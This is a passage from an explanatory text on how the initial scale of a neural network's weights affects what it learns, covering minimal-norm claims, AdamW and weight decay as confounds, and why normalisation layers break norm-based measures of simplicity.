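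These experiments show that scale changes what a transformer learns and when, but not that the transformer reaches a minimal norm. Kur and colleagues compare training and test errors, and they say that extending their theory to transformers requires finding the representation in which the target is sparse. Modular arithmetic also has an exact rule and no noise, so it may favour late learning more than ordinary text does.

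Woodworth and colleagues reported in 2020 that deep ReLU networks show a qualitatively similar transition as their initial scale changes, including on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The image experiments described earlier differ in how much scale affected accuracy. The lazy regime lowered VGG-11's test accuracy, partly because the network failed to fit its training set, while smaller weights simplified the networks of Frei and colleagues with almost no effect on accuracy.

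Direct evidence about minimal norm comes from small problems, where researchers can calculate the minimum, which is usually unknown in larger ones. Wide networks trained on 32 orthonormal points from PyTorch's default initialisation ended with norms far above the minimum. Woodworth and colleagues note that the initial weights may have to be so small that experiments close to the small-initialisation limit are infeasible, which could explain why others had struggled to demonstrate norm minimisation in matrix factorisation.

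### What else changes with the scale

An experiment that varies only the initial scale may not isolate its effect, because the best learning rate for one scale may be poor for another. Montanari and Urbani point out that test error also depends on the choice of optimiser, even when the training error is the same, and on the learning rate, batch size and stopping time.

The transformers in the modular arithmetic experiment trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that, unlike gradient flow, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each step therefore typically moves a weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. After k steps, a weight that started at size α has changed by a fraction of at most about kη/α. Doubling both η and α leaves this fraction the same, so the ratio η/α matters as well as α itself. Scaling the output is also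 no longer equivalent to scaling the initial weights, because that equivalence relied on gradient flow.

AdamW also applies weight decay. If a network trained with it becomes simpler late in training, the cause may be the weight decay, the initial scale or both. Separating them requires runs at each scale with different amounts of weight decay, including none.

Normalisation layers complicate the comparison further. They rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by r > 0 leaves every prediction unchanged. The weights become r times larger and their gradient r times smaller, so the relative change in the weights at each step of plain gradient descent is r² times smaller. Starting with weights ten times larger therefore has the same effect as dividing that layer's learning rate by 100.

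In such a layer, the sum of squared weights does not measure how complicated the function is. Shrinking the weights towards zero makes their norm arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, so no network that fits the data perfectly has the smallest norm. A claim about minimal norm in a network with these layers has to specify which weights count and how to fix their scale.
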